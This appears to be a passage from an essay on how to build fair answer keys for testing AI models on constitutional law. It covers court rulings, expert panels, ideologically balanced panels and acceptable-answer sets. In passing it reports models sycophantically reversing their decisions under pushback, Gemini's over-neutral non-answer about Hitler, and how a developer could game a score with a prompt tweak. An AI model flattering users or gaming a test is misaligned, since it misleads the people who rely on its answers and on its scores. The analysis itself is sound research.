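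When given no interpretive method, the models followed the precedents then in force. Both of those answers would be wrong if graded against the Court's rulings as of July 2023. Coan and Surden read them as cautious adherence to existing law, though a researcher might take them as signs of a liberal lean. The same caution would have produced conservative answers if the precedents had been conservative.

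The originalist answer on admissions is more suspicious. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models answered that originalism required the Court to end it. They may have done so because they had learned to associate originalism with conservative politics.

The brief originalist prompt also produced the answers the Court later gave in both cases. A developer could therefore have raised either model's score on an answer key based on the Court's decisions by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions, without teaching it any law.

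Coan and Surden then gave the models standard arguments against each answer and asked them to rewrite their decisions. Both models reversed themselves every time. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Asking for a rewrite after presenting only one side may also have encouraged the reversals. Coan and Surden describe the exercise as an illustration, not a robust experiment. Companies have since replaced both models several times.

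Newer models still respond to how someone frames the case. Zheng and colleagues gave ten models an anonymous profile of a justice's legal philosophy, based on that justice's earlier opinions, and asked how the justice would decide. For justices who had dissented, the share of correct answers rose from 9% without a profile to 41% with one. For justices who had written for the majority, it fell from 91% to 83%. The profile included a rating for conservative or liberal politics, but most of the overall improvement remained when the researchers removed the rating, so the models were evidently using some of the legal philosophy too.

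*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) is the closest recent work on counterarguments. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, rather than repeating the *Dobbs* exercise. Four AI models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and 20 model setups acted as judges. Each model judge read one argument from each side, written by different advocates.

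The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments. They measured persuadability as half the gap between two advocates' wins, divided by the number of trials. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials and the other won 25, the score would be 25/100, or 0.25.

All 20 setups could be persuaded to some extent. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. For GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was around 60%. When the best advocate faced the worst, those three models sided with the best in roughly 66% to 79% of trials.

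That's less alarming than reversing every time, though the setup was also fairer, since the judges heard both sides. We want judges to respond to good arguments. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low score isn't always good, because a judge that decides at random can't be persuaded either. Still, if the quality of a brief can change a model's verdict, an examiner who asks each disputed question once, in one wording, gets a result that depends partly on that wording. Asking in several ways and reporting how often the verdict changes would at least show how firm it is.

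### Political opinions and errors of law

The Washington Post tests that Frazier and Reddie cited had little to do with law. For the Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest.

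The length limit leaves little room for a second point of view, although Gemini usually included one. OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products.

These answers are about what the law should be. GPT-5.5 favored replacing the Electoral College with a national popular vote, but a model can give that answer and still correctly state that the Constitution requires the Electoral College. It can also argue against the death penalty and correctly report that the Court allows it. One question closer to constitutional law was about *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. Google's and Anthropic's models gave both sides. OpenAI's answered that the decision should be overturned, which isn't a mistake about what the Court held.

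A model's verdicts lean if they tend to favor the same political side in live disputes. A model makes an error of law if it answers a settled question wrongly, such as by getting the holding of *Citizens United* backwards or telling an official to ignore a court order. A model can have either problem without the other, but a single score for agreement with the Court combines them. Suppose two models each match the Court in 80 cases out of 100. The first differs from the majority in 20 cases decided 5–4, each time giving the liberal answer that four justices also gave. The second differs in 20 cases decided 9–0, which probably means it has misunderstood the law.

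An examiner could distinguish the two problems by reporting separate scores for unanimous and divided cases. Political leaning is a poor explanation for a model's frequent disagreement with all nine justices.

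## Expert panels as the answer key

An examiner who doesn't want to rely on the Supreme Court's majority can ask constitutional experts instead. A panel of, say, nine experts votes on each question, and the majority's answer goes into the key. The panel can answer questions that no court has decided, and its answers don't change when a justice dies.

### How opinions become a key

Building an expert key usually takes four steps:

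1. The examiner recruits the experts. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, found 83 by reading their writings, checking their experience and asking colleagues for referrals. They ended up with 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the group had clerked for a justice.
2. Each expert answers alone. Martin and colleagues' experts didn't discuss their answers with others working on the same case, so nobody could defer to a famous colleague.
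3. The experts may then discuss the questions on which they differ. Someone who overlooked a precedent can correct the mistake, but someone with a defensible minority view may also give in.
4. The examiner turns the answers into one label by a majority vote, by consensus or by letting an arbiter decide.

Benchmark builders combine these steps in different ways. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students labeled paragraphs from court opinions by their style of reasoning. When they had little confidence in a label, they discussed the paragraph and replaced the label with one chosen by majority vote. For *MAUD* (2023), a benchmark on merger agreements, law students worked in teams of three until they agreed, or passed the question to an experienced lawyer. Lawyers who reviewed the students' work reported agreeing with it about 80% of the time, but the project didn't keep the records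 needed to calculate how often the students agreed with one another.

*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) used an arbiter to settle disagreements between labelers about the types of argument in court decisions. It found that most of the disagreements had good reasons on both sides. The arbiter still had to choose one label, and sometimes overruled a solution that the labelers had agreed on.

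Researchers want a single label because it makes scoring simple. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), majority voting is the most common way to get one, and the label for a yes-or-no question is typically a 0 or 1. A panel that splits 5–4 on the right to keep a handgun at home therefore produces the same kind of label as one that agrees 9–0 on the minimum age of a president, and a model that gives the minority's answer in the 5–4 case gets no credit.

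*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that researchers can discard a question if no answer wins a majority. That rule would never remove a disputed question from this test, because nine people answering yes or no always produce a majority. Publishing the vote counts would at least show readers which points depended on a close vote.

### Who builds legal benchmarks

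Somebody has to choose the experts and the questions. Guha and colleagues compare four groups that could build public benchmarks for legal AI.

| Builder | Advantage | Interest or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Money and technical skill | They want to sell their products, so they may choose tasks and measures that flatter them |
| Law firms and other buyers | They know how lawyers use the tools | They compete with one another, so they have reason to keep results private |
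| Academics and nonprofits | Technical rigor and no financial stake | They lack money and often don't see how lawyers use the tools |
| Government bodies | A duty to serve the public | They often lack technical expertise and struggle to assess subjective legal quality |

Who builds a test can make a large difference to the result. When academics tested a Thomson Reuters legal research tool, it made things up in response to 33% of their questions. The company replied that its own tests found an error rate of 10%. Guha and colleagues think the two sides may have asked different questions, but nobody can check because the company didn't publish its questions.

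If funding allows, Guha and colleagues favor an independent body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has tested face recognition systems since 1994. The agency uses private data, which makes its test hard to game. But it can score face matches without a panel's opinion, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact.

Guha and colleagues suggest that people may trust academics to be objective because they have no financial stake, but on a constitutional question a political stake matters more. They also recommend using more experts on subjective tasks to average out individual preferences. That works if the experts lean in different directions, but if most lean the same way, a larger panel will reproduce that lean more reliably.

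### The politics of law professors

Law professors are an obvious source of constitutional experts, and most of them are liberal. *The Legal Academy's Ideological Uniformity* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 15% of American law professors were conservative, compared with 35% of lawyers.

The researchers started with the 10,040 professors in a 2012 directory and looked for their political donations. Their scale places politicians by how many donors they share, then gives each donor the weighted average of the scores of the politicians who received the money. Barack Obama is at −1.16 and Mitt Romney at 0.90. A professor who gave two-thirds of her donations to Bernie Sanders (−1.89) and the rest to Obama would score −1.65. Zero is the average for American donors, and the researchers counted anyone above it as conservative.

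Only 64% of the professors had donated, so the politics of the rest are unknown. Even if the nondonors were twice as likely to be conservative, only about 20% of all the professors would be. Part of the gap between professors and lawyers reflects where they studied and what they specialize in. Among people who attended the same law school and work in the same field, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11.

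An examiner who recruits from the most prestigious schools will probably find even fewer conservatives. Bonica and colleagues found that the conservative share of the faculty falls by about two percentage points for every 30 places a school rises in the rankings.

Newer figures are more lopsided, though they measure different things:

- Martínez and Tobia, in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, surveyed more than 600 professors. About 9% called themselves conservative and 78% liberal, according to The College Fix's *Only 9 percent of law professors are conservative, study finds*. Most of the respondents came from the top 50 schools, which may have lowered the conservative share.
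- The law professor Derek Muller found 3,284 law faculty who donated to either party between 2017 and early 2023. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that 95.9% of them gave only to Democrats and 2.7% only to Republicans. These figures show which party the donors supported, not how liberal or conservative they were.

Suppose an examiner picks nine professors at random from a large pool that is 15% conservative and 85% liberal. The chance that conservatives hold at least five seats is about 0.6%, or one panel in 178. This is the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(9−*k*) for *k* from 5 to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. The table repeats the calculation for other pools, using Bonica and colleagues' estimates for lawyers and judges.

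| Pool | Conservative share | Panels of nine with no conservatives | Panels of nine with a conservative majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law professors, newer survey | 9% | 43% | 0.05% |
| Law professors, donation study | 15% | 23% | 0.6% |
| Lawyers | 35% | 2% | 17% |
| Federal appeals judges | 52% | 0.1% | 55% |

Adding professors to a panel makes a conservative majority even less likely. If 15% of professors are conservative, the chance is about 6% for a panel of three and 0.007% for a panel of 21.

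The calculation assumes that everyone belongs to one of two camps, although about 13% of the professors in the newer survey described themselves as neither liberal nor conservative. An examiner could also reserve equal numbers of seats for each side instead of choosing at random. But the usual method of asking colleagues for referrals does nothing to correct the imbalance, and may make it worse if professors recommend people who think like them.

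The imbalance also affects whether the public would trust the answer key. In 2017, more than 10% of American law professors signed a letter opposing Jeff Sessions's nomination as attorney general. A spokeswoman for Sessions dismissed them as "far-left academics". Bonica and colleagues matched 754 of the signatories to donation records and found that only 4% were conservative. A developer whose model failed a test written by law professors could make the same complaint and cite similar evidence.

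### Whether legal training restrains politics

A panel's politics would matter less if its members could set them aside. Lawyers spend years learning to argue for clients they dislike and to follow precedents they disagree with.

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether that training works. They gave two legal problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Both problems required interpreting an ambiguous statute, and they varied one politically charged detail that had no bearing on the law.

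In one problem, people had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve. Participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the containers belonged to aid workers helping migrants cross the border illegally, and half that they belonged to construction workers building a border fence.

In the other problem, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning center without knowing it was a crime. The center either supported or opposed abortion, depending on the version. Participants had to decide whether the officer's ignorance of the law was a defense.

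Kahan and colleagues measured participants' values with four questions about equality and individual freedom. Among members of the public with hierarchical, individualist values, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. Among those with egalitarian, communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%, respectively. Most judges and lawyers found no violation in either version.

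The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged across both problems.

| Group | Effect, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The margin for judges does not rule out a modest bias, but Kahan and colleagues calculate that their results are 20 times more consistent with no effect on judges than with an effect of ten points. The same judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, so they did have strong political views. Kahan and colleagues conclude that training and experience had taught them which features of a legal problem matter.

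This is good evidence that a mostly liberal panel could write a fair key for many legal questions. The study didn't test law professors as a group, but most of them had the same training as other lawyers.

The experiment is less informative about unresolved constitutional disputes. A judge can decide whether a water container is debris without a view on immigration, because the political detail in the case was legally irrelevant. It is much harder to decide whether the Constitution protects abortion without some view of what liberty includes, which is one of the things liberals and conservatives disagree about.

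Kahan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci in which judges' politics didn't affect whether they admitted evidence about the death penalty, but did tend to match their rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't regard the second result as bias, because the constitutional question calls for a moral judgment, much as Dworkin thought legal questions do.

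That may be a fair defense of the judges, but it doesn't help the examiner. If honest liberals and honest conservatives reach different answers, the conservatives' answers will count as wrong under a key written mostly by liberals, even if nobody on the panel is biased. Bonica and colleagues also cite research in which law professors' politics predicted the conclusions of their scholarship. Legal training doesn't produce agreement on method either, since Martínez and Tobia found that professors remain divided on some long-standing debates about legal theory.

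### When the experts and the Court disagree

Experts in constitutional law can disagree with the Supreme Court even when they are trying to predict its decisions. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared legal experts' predictions with those of a statistical model for the term that began in October 2002. The same four researchers report the results in detail in a separate paper (Martin and colleagues).

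The model used six facts about each case: the lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or conservative direction, and whether the party appealing had challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. It based its predictions on patterns in 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices and used no legal arguments. The experts could use anything, including the briefs. The model and the experts both made their predictions before the Court heard each case.

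The model predicted 75.0% of the 68 outcomes correctly, and the experts' individual predictions were right 59.1% of the time. Combining the experts into small panels didn't help. The majority view was right in 58.8% of cases and wrong in 30.9%, and the experts were evenly split in the other 10.3%.

The experts predicted individual justices' votes slightly better than the model, 67.9% to 66.7%. But they did worst on Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. They did better than the model in technical cases about the powers of courts. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, for example, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues warn that another term and another group of experts could have produced a different winner.

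The contest is only indirect evidence about an expert answer key, because the experts were predicting the Court's decisions rather than giving their own views. They also didn't know the outcomes, whereas a panel asked about *Heller* would know what the Court held. Still, an examiner who uses a panel's answers in place of future Supreme Court rulings should expect many mismatches.

For past cases, the two keys conflict whenever most of the panel agrees with the dissenters. If the panel thinks *Heller* was wrong, a model that says the Second Amendment protects keeping a handgun at home gets a point under the Court key but not under the expert key. Asking what the Court held would remove the conflict. A government agent has to follow that holding even if the panel disagrees with it.

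### The sample test under an expert key

If the panel sides with the dissenters in 15 of the 20 disputes and with the majority in the other five, all three models still get 80 points on the settled questions.

| Model | Court key | Expert key |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-siding | 100, pass | 85, fail |
| Dissent-siding | 80, fail | 95, pass |
| Both-sides | 80, fail | 80, fail |

If every expert voted with a political camp, a panel with a liberal majority would join the dissenters in all 20 disputes, and the majority-siding model would score only 80. Each dispute in which the panel joins the dissenters moves a point from the majority-siding model to the dissent-siding one, just as a reversal by the Court would. The majority-siding model fails if there are 11 or more such disputes, so it could fail even if the experts did not always vote with their camp.

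A developer may have to satisfy one agency that uses the Court key and another that uses the expert key. A model can pass both tests if it gets the settled questions right, gives the shared answer in the five disputes where the keys agree, and sides with the Court on five to ten of the other 15. It doesn't matter which ones, so the developer could choose them at random.

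## Panels balanced by ideology

A balanced panel has equal numbers of experts from opposed ideological camps and a stated rule for combining their votes. A panel of three conservatives and six liberals is more diverse than a panel of nine liberals, but the liberals can still outvote the conservatives on every question.

The examiner has to reserve seats for each side, because a random draw usually won't produce an even split. Even if the pool is half liberal and half conservative, only about a quarter of ten-member panels will split five to five. Sachs (2019), in *Supreme Court as Superweapon*, makes a similar point against a plan to draw Supreme Court panels by lot. Since most law professors are liberal, the examiner would probably have to recruit some conservatives from among judges and practicing lawyers.

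### Three voting rules

Under a simple majority rule, the answer with more than half the votes goes into the answer key. If each camp votes as a bloc, every live dispute ends in a tie, and whoever breaks the ties decides all 20 disputes in the sample test. Commercial arbitration often avoids ties by letting each side pick one arbitrator and having those two agree on a third. *How to Save the Supreme Court* (Epps and Sitaraman, 2019) cites an insurance contract from 1793 that used this method. A tie-breaker chosen this way will probably be a moderate, but the key will still record one person's opinions on the disputes.

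If a panel of ten is split evenly between liberals and conservatives, a supermajority rule of seven votes means that an answer needs at least two votes from each camp. Some state supreme courts also have supermajority rules. Nebraska's needs five of its seven judges to strike down a law, and North Dakota's needs four of five. Such a rule protects a minority camp only if that camp has enough seats. On a panel of eight liberals and two conservatives, all seven votes could come from liberals.

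A cross-camp rule checks each camp separately. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, call the measure max-min agreement. For an answer *s*, it is

*a*(*s*) = min{*a*(*s*, conservatives), *a*(*s*, liberals)},

where *a*(*s*, conservatives) is the share of the conservatives who give that answer, and likewise for the liberals. The answer enters the key only if *a*(*s*) is at least some threshold *t*.

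Here are some invented votes from a panel with ten members in each camp. The supermajority rule requires 14 of the 20 votes, and *t* is 0.8.

| Answer | Conservatives | Liberals | Simple majority | Supermajority | Cross-camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state may not ignore a federal court order it dislikes | 9 | 10 | In | In | In (0.9) |
| The First Amendment protects flag burning | 5 | 10 | In | In | Out (0.5) |
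| The Second Amendment protects keeping a handgun at home | 9 | 3 | In | Out | Out (0.3) |

The opposite answer on handguns also fails because only one conservative gave it, so the examiner drops the question. A threshold of 0.5 would admit the flag-burning answer, while a threshold of 1 would let a single dissenter remove the question about court orders.

Konya and colleagues used the measure in 2024 to look for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They picked out promising statements, had a language model combine and reword them, and put the results to a final vote. Every final statement had at least 84% agreement on each side. That level of agreement is impressive during a war, but the participants were all peacebuilders, and the process was designed to find statements both sides could accept. An examiner who wants to ask a model a constitutional question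 about handguns can't replace it with one that is easier to agree on.

### A Supreme Court with equal party blocs

The best-known plan for a balanced legal body is Epps and Sitaraman's "Balanced Bench". The Supreme Court would have five justices affiliated with the Democrats and five with the Republicans. Those ten would choose five more from the lower courts for nonrenewable one-year terms. They would have to choose unanimously or by a large supermajority, and two years ahead, which would make it harder to pick colleagues with particular cases in mind. If they couldn't agree, the Court would hear no cases that year.

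Each bloc would want to keep out the other side's loyalists, so Epps and Sitaraman expect the ten justices to settle on judges whose votes are hard to predict. They think party quotas without these extra justices would strengthen the impression that justices vote by party.

The Constitution requires the president to nominate Supreme Court justices and the Senate to confirm them, so the plan's proposal to let justices choose their colleagues seems to violate its text. Epps and Sitaraman reply that federal judges already sit temporarily on other courts without a new appointment, and that the chief justice alone picks the members of the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance.

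A second objection is that party quotas limit the president's choice and may exclude people who belong to neither party. In 2019, a federal appeals court struck down Delaware's rule dividing judicial seats between the two major parties because it excluded everyone else. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2020 because the plaintiff lacked standing, which left the underlying question open. The objection wouldn't apply to a private examiner, but it might apply to a federal agency, which could reduce the risk by choosing panelists for their published legal views instead of their party registration.

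The Supreme Court has also been evenly divided by accident, when Antonin Scalia's death in February 2016 left it with eight justices for more than a year. The justices often looked for narrow grounds they could agree on, and the term that began that October had the most consensus in over 70 years. But they tied 4–4 on some of the biggest cases, including one about President Obama's plan to give work permits to some undocumented parents. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place, so one regional appeals court in effect decided the matter for the whole country.

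Ideological balance is easier to achieve on a test than on a court because an examiner can leave out a question on which the panel ties, whereas a court must still give the parties a result.

### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Party leaders in Congress take turns sending names to the president. Most important decisions, including whether to open an investigation, need four votes, so neither party can act alone. Epps and Sitaraman doubt that the commission is a good model, citing its partisan fights and gridlock.

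When the commission deadlocks, the campaign under suspicion benefits. A deadlocked panel could likewise help a developer, because any question on which the camps disagree is dropped from the test, including questions the developer's model would have failed.

A cap on one party's seats also doesn't guarantee the other party any. By law, no more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may come from one party, but after President Trump fired Slaughter and the other Democrat, only Republicans were left. If a president removed one camp from a grading panel, the other could keep adding answers to the key under a simple majority rule, but not under a cross-camp rule, which requires agreement from both.

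### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, is probably the largest working system that relies on agreement between opposing camps. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

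The system doesn't ask anyone about their politics. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it works out viewpoints from the ratings, with no preset labels such as "liberal" or "conservative". It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generously this user rates notes, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The two *f* terms are the user's and the note's positions on a line, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful when *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

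Suppose *μ* is 0.3 and two equally strict users (*i*ᵤ = 0) have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5 gets predicted ratings of 1 from the first user and 0 from the second. A note with broader appeal, with *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0.1, gets 0.9 and 0.7, and only this note passes. A thousand more users at +1 would raise the partisan note's average rating, but the system should account for their high ratings through their viewpoint and keep *i*ₙ low.

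*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Some of the unpublished notes surely deserved to stay unpublished. But people on both sides can recognize a scam, and they agree much less often about immigration. An answer key that requires agreement between the two sides will probably follow the same pattern, keeping questions about the length of a senator's term and losing those about abortion.

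### When both parties rate the same answers

A balanced panel can also judge whether an answer leans to one side without deciding which answer is right. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans answers from 24 AI models to questions on 30 political topics, with the models' names removed, and asked which way each answer leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford's business school reported that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

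In a later round, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans saw a larger left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality marks to answers that people had rated as unslanted.

People who disagree about the death penalty can often agree on which way an answer about it leans. An examiner could therefore ask a balanced panel to review a finished key and mark the answers that favor one side. But an answer can lean without being wrong. The study used questions about values, which have no correct answer, and a panelist might rate an accurate report of a conservative Supreme Court decision as conservative.

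### Who assigns people to camps?

Party registration is easy to check but also easy to manipulate. In the early 2000s, two Republican members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights re-registered as independents, which let President George W. Bush appoint two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had been until recently. If a grading panel relied on registration, a liberal registered as a Republican could take a conservative seat and make a disputed answer look as if both sides accepted it.

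An examiner could let each camp choose its own panelists, as the two sides do in arbitration. *Legal Realignment*, Re's 2025 article in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes the conservative and libertarian Federalist Society and the liberal American Constitution Society as lawyers' organizations that often stand in for the parties. Each organization could nominate half the panel. Both would have reason to choose people who really hold their side's views, though perhaps also people who never compromise.

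The Community Notes method doesn't use labels, but the examiner would need a separate set of questions to sort the experts, as a researcher does to sort models for a DIF study.

### Why two camps, and does party match method?

Lawyers don't disagree only along party lines. Re describes legal thought as having two dimensions, one political and one about method. Some jurists put more weight on constraint, meaning fixed rules and the words of the text, and others on discretion, meaning room to adapt the law to circumstances. Re gives an example of each combination:

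| | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Scalia | Kagan |
| Discretion | Alito | Breyer |

A panel of five lawyers like Scalia and five like Kagan would be politically balanced, but all ten would favor constraint. If they agreed on an answer, a lawyer like Alito or Breyer might still reject it for reasons of method. A panel split evenly between originalists and living constitutionalists might also be politically unbalanced if the examiner didn't check the members' politics, since several of the originalists could be liberals.

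Community Notes has a similar problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters differ along a second dimension besides politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as public health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The system uses only one dimension, so it can't show what divided people over the unpublished notes.

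The cross-camp formula works with any number of groups, so an examiner could use all four of Re's combinations. But splitting a camp into smaller groups can never raise the minimum agreement and will often lower it. Konya and colleagues worried that a statement could bridge the main divide and still fail because of one small subgroup, so they also accepted statements that did well under a version of the Community Notes method. Two political camps seem reasonable when the complaint is that a test rewards one party's politics, but the examiner shouldn't present the result as neutral about legal method.

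### Ideas that change sides

A panel that starts out balanced may not stay that way. In the 1980s, Scalia championed *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2024, all six conservative justices voted to overrule it, and the three liberals defended it. Re adds that conservatives generally opposed strong free speech rights in the 1960s and 1970s, when liberals supported them, and that the two sides had switched positions by the 2010s.

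Re argues that judges in power want discretion so that they can govern, while judges out of power want rules that restrain the majority. Judges' wish to look consistent slows the change in their approach, and new appointments speed it up. Liberals favored discretion when they controlled the Supreme Court in the 1960s, and conservatives responded by demanding fidelity to the text. Now that conservatives control the Court, Re expects them to drift toward discretion.

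Gun law may be an early constitutional example. In *Bruen* (2022), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the conservative majority that gun regulations need support in the country's historical tradition, and many readers took this to require a close historical precedent. Two years later, in *Rahimi*, the Court upheld a ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders, relying on the broader principles behind older laws. Only Thomas dissented. Re's theory rests on selected examples like these, not a count of all the Court's decisions, and it probably explains past reversals better than it predicts the next one.

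A panel balanced by ideology may come to reflect outdated political divisions. Someone chosen in 1975 as a typical conservative on free speech would have been an unusual one by 2015. The examiner can limit this problem by giving panelists short terms and having each new panel vote on the whole answer key again.

Repeated votes would change the answer key, but requiring both camps to agree makes reversals unlikely. If one camp changes its mind, the question drops out of the key. The correct answer would switch from "yes" to "no" only if both camps changed their minds, whereas one new justice can be enough to switch it in a key based on the Court's rulings.

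### Weak positions with a veto

Requiring agreement from both camps can protect bad arguments as well as good ones. With a threshold of 0.8 in each camp of ten, any three members of one camp can remove a question by disagreeing with the rest. If three conservatives, or three liberals, came to believe that a state may ignore federal court orders, the test would no longer check whether a model answers that question correctly, even though 17 of the 20 panelists still agreed on the answer.

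Hall cites Google's Gemini as an example of where too much neutrality can lead. In February 2024, someone asked it whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it declined to choose. Google soon fixed that response. Hall thinks AI systems should present several perspectives when a question depends on competing values, but say plainly when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one answer.

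An examiner could require a panelist who vetoes a question to explain the objection in writing and cite legal authority. This would deter careless or tactical vetoes, especially if the examiner published the explanations. But if a camp stood by a bad argument, someone would have to overrule it, and that person would then be deciding which constitutional positions are respectable. A veto seems worth having on close questions. The examiner could protect a short list of basic questions from vetoes, such as whether officials must obey a court order addressed to them, and let a panel remove one only if most members of each camp agreed.

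### The sample test under a balanced panel

Suppose the panel agrees on all 80 settled questions and on two of the 20 disputes, both times for the Supreme Court's position. A dispute can pass despite some dissent, because agreement from eight of ten members in each camp would be enough. On the other 18 disputes, the camps vote as blocs.

| Voting rule | Questions | Majority-siding | Dissent-siding | Both-sides |
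|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, conservative tie-breaker | 100 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Simple majority, liberal tie-breaker | 100 | 82% | 98% | 80% |
| Supermajority or cross-camp agreement | 82 | 100% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

With a tie-breaker, one person's politics still decides which model passes. Under the other two rules, all three models pass. The dissent-siding and both-sides models lose points only on the two remaining disputes, each scoring 80 out of 82. The majority-siding model still has a small advantage. With the pass mark now at 74 correct answers, it can miss eight settled questions, while the other two can miss only six.

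The shorter test no longer covers 18 of the disputes, including the one about handguns at home. A model could pass it and then help a city official seize handguns that residents lawfully keep. As with the Court key, the examiner could restore the 18 questions by asking what the Court has held. Otherwise, an agency that wanted to use the model for firearms work would have to test it separately for that, and would know to do so only if the examiner published the list of dropped questions.

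## Accepting every defensible answer

An examiner can keep a question that a panel disagrees about by grading it against an acceptable-answer set, which lists every defensible answer. A model loses the point only if its answer is outside the set. The set for the handgun question has at least two answers, since serious lawyers defend both "yes" and "no", while a settled question has only one.

The examiner can ask for any one defensible answer or require the model to lay out all of them. AI researchers call the stricter version Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

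### Questions that nobody can fail

If the examiner accepts any one defensible answer, and both "yes" and "no" are defensible, every model that answers gets the point, even one that knows nothing about the Second Amendment. Each model then gets 20 guaranteed points on the sample test. With the pass mark at 90, a model needs only 70 of the 80 settled questions, or 87.5%. To keep the standard on settled law at 90%, the examiner would have to raise the pass mark to 92.

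Open-ended questions reduce the problem because a model can get them wrong. Asked which weapons the Second Amendment protects, a model might answer that it covers only those that existed in the 18th century. In *Heller*, Justice Scalia described that argument as "bordering on the frivolous". An examiner could reject that answer and still accept both the majority's and the dissenters' readings of the amendment.

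### How many views models include

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a question's Overton window as the set of all reasonable answers to it, and calls a response Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

Popularity is a sensible guide for questions about values. On a constitutional question, selecting answers by popularity would include common legal mistakes and could exclude a sound argument that only specialists know. Lawyers would therefore have to write the sets of acceptable answers, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that relying on expert annotators may be difficult to scale.

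In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Overton window models cover. They recruited 1,208 people chosen to match the US population and used 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, which asked Americans to rate models' slant. The other 45 were mostly about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

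Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented it, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the response an average rating of at least 4. Its coverage is the fraction of these viewpoints that it covers.

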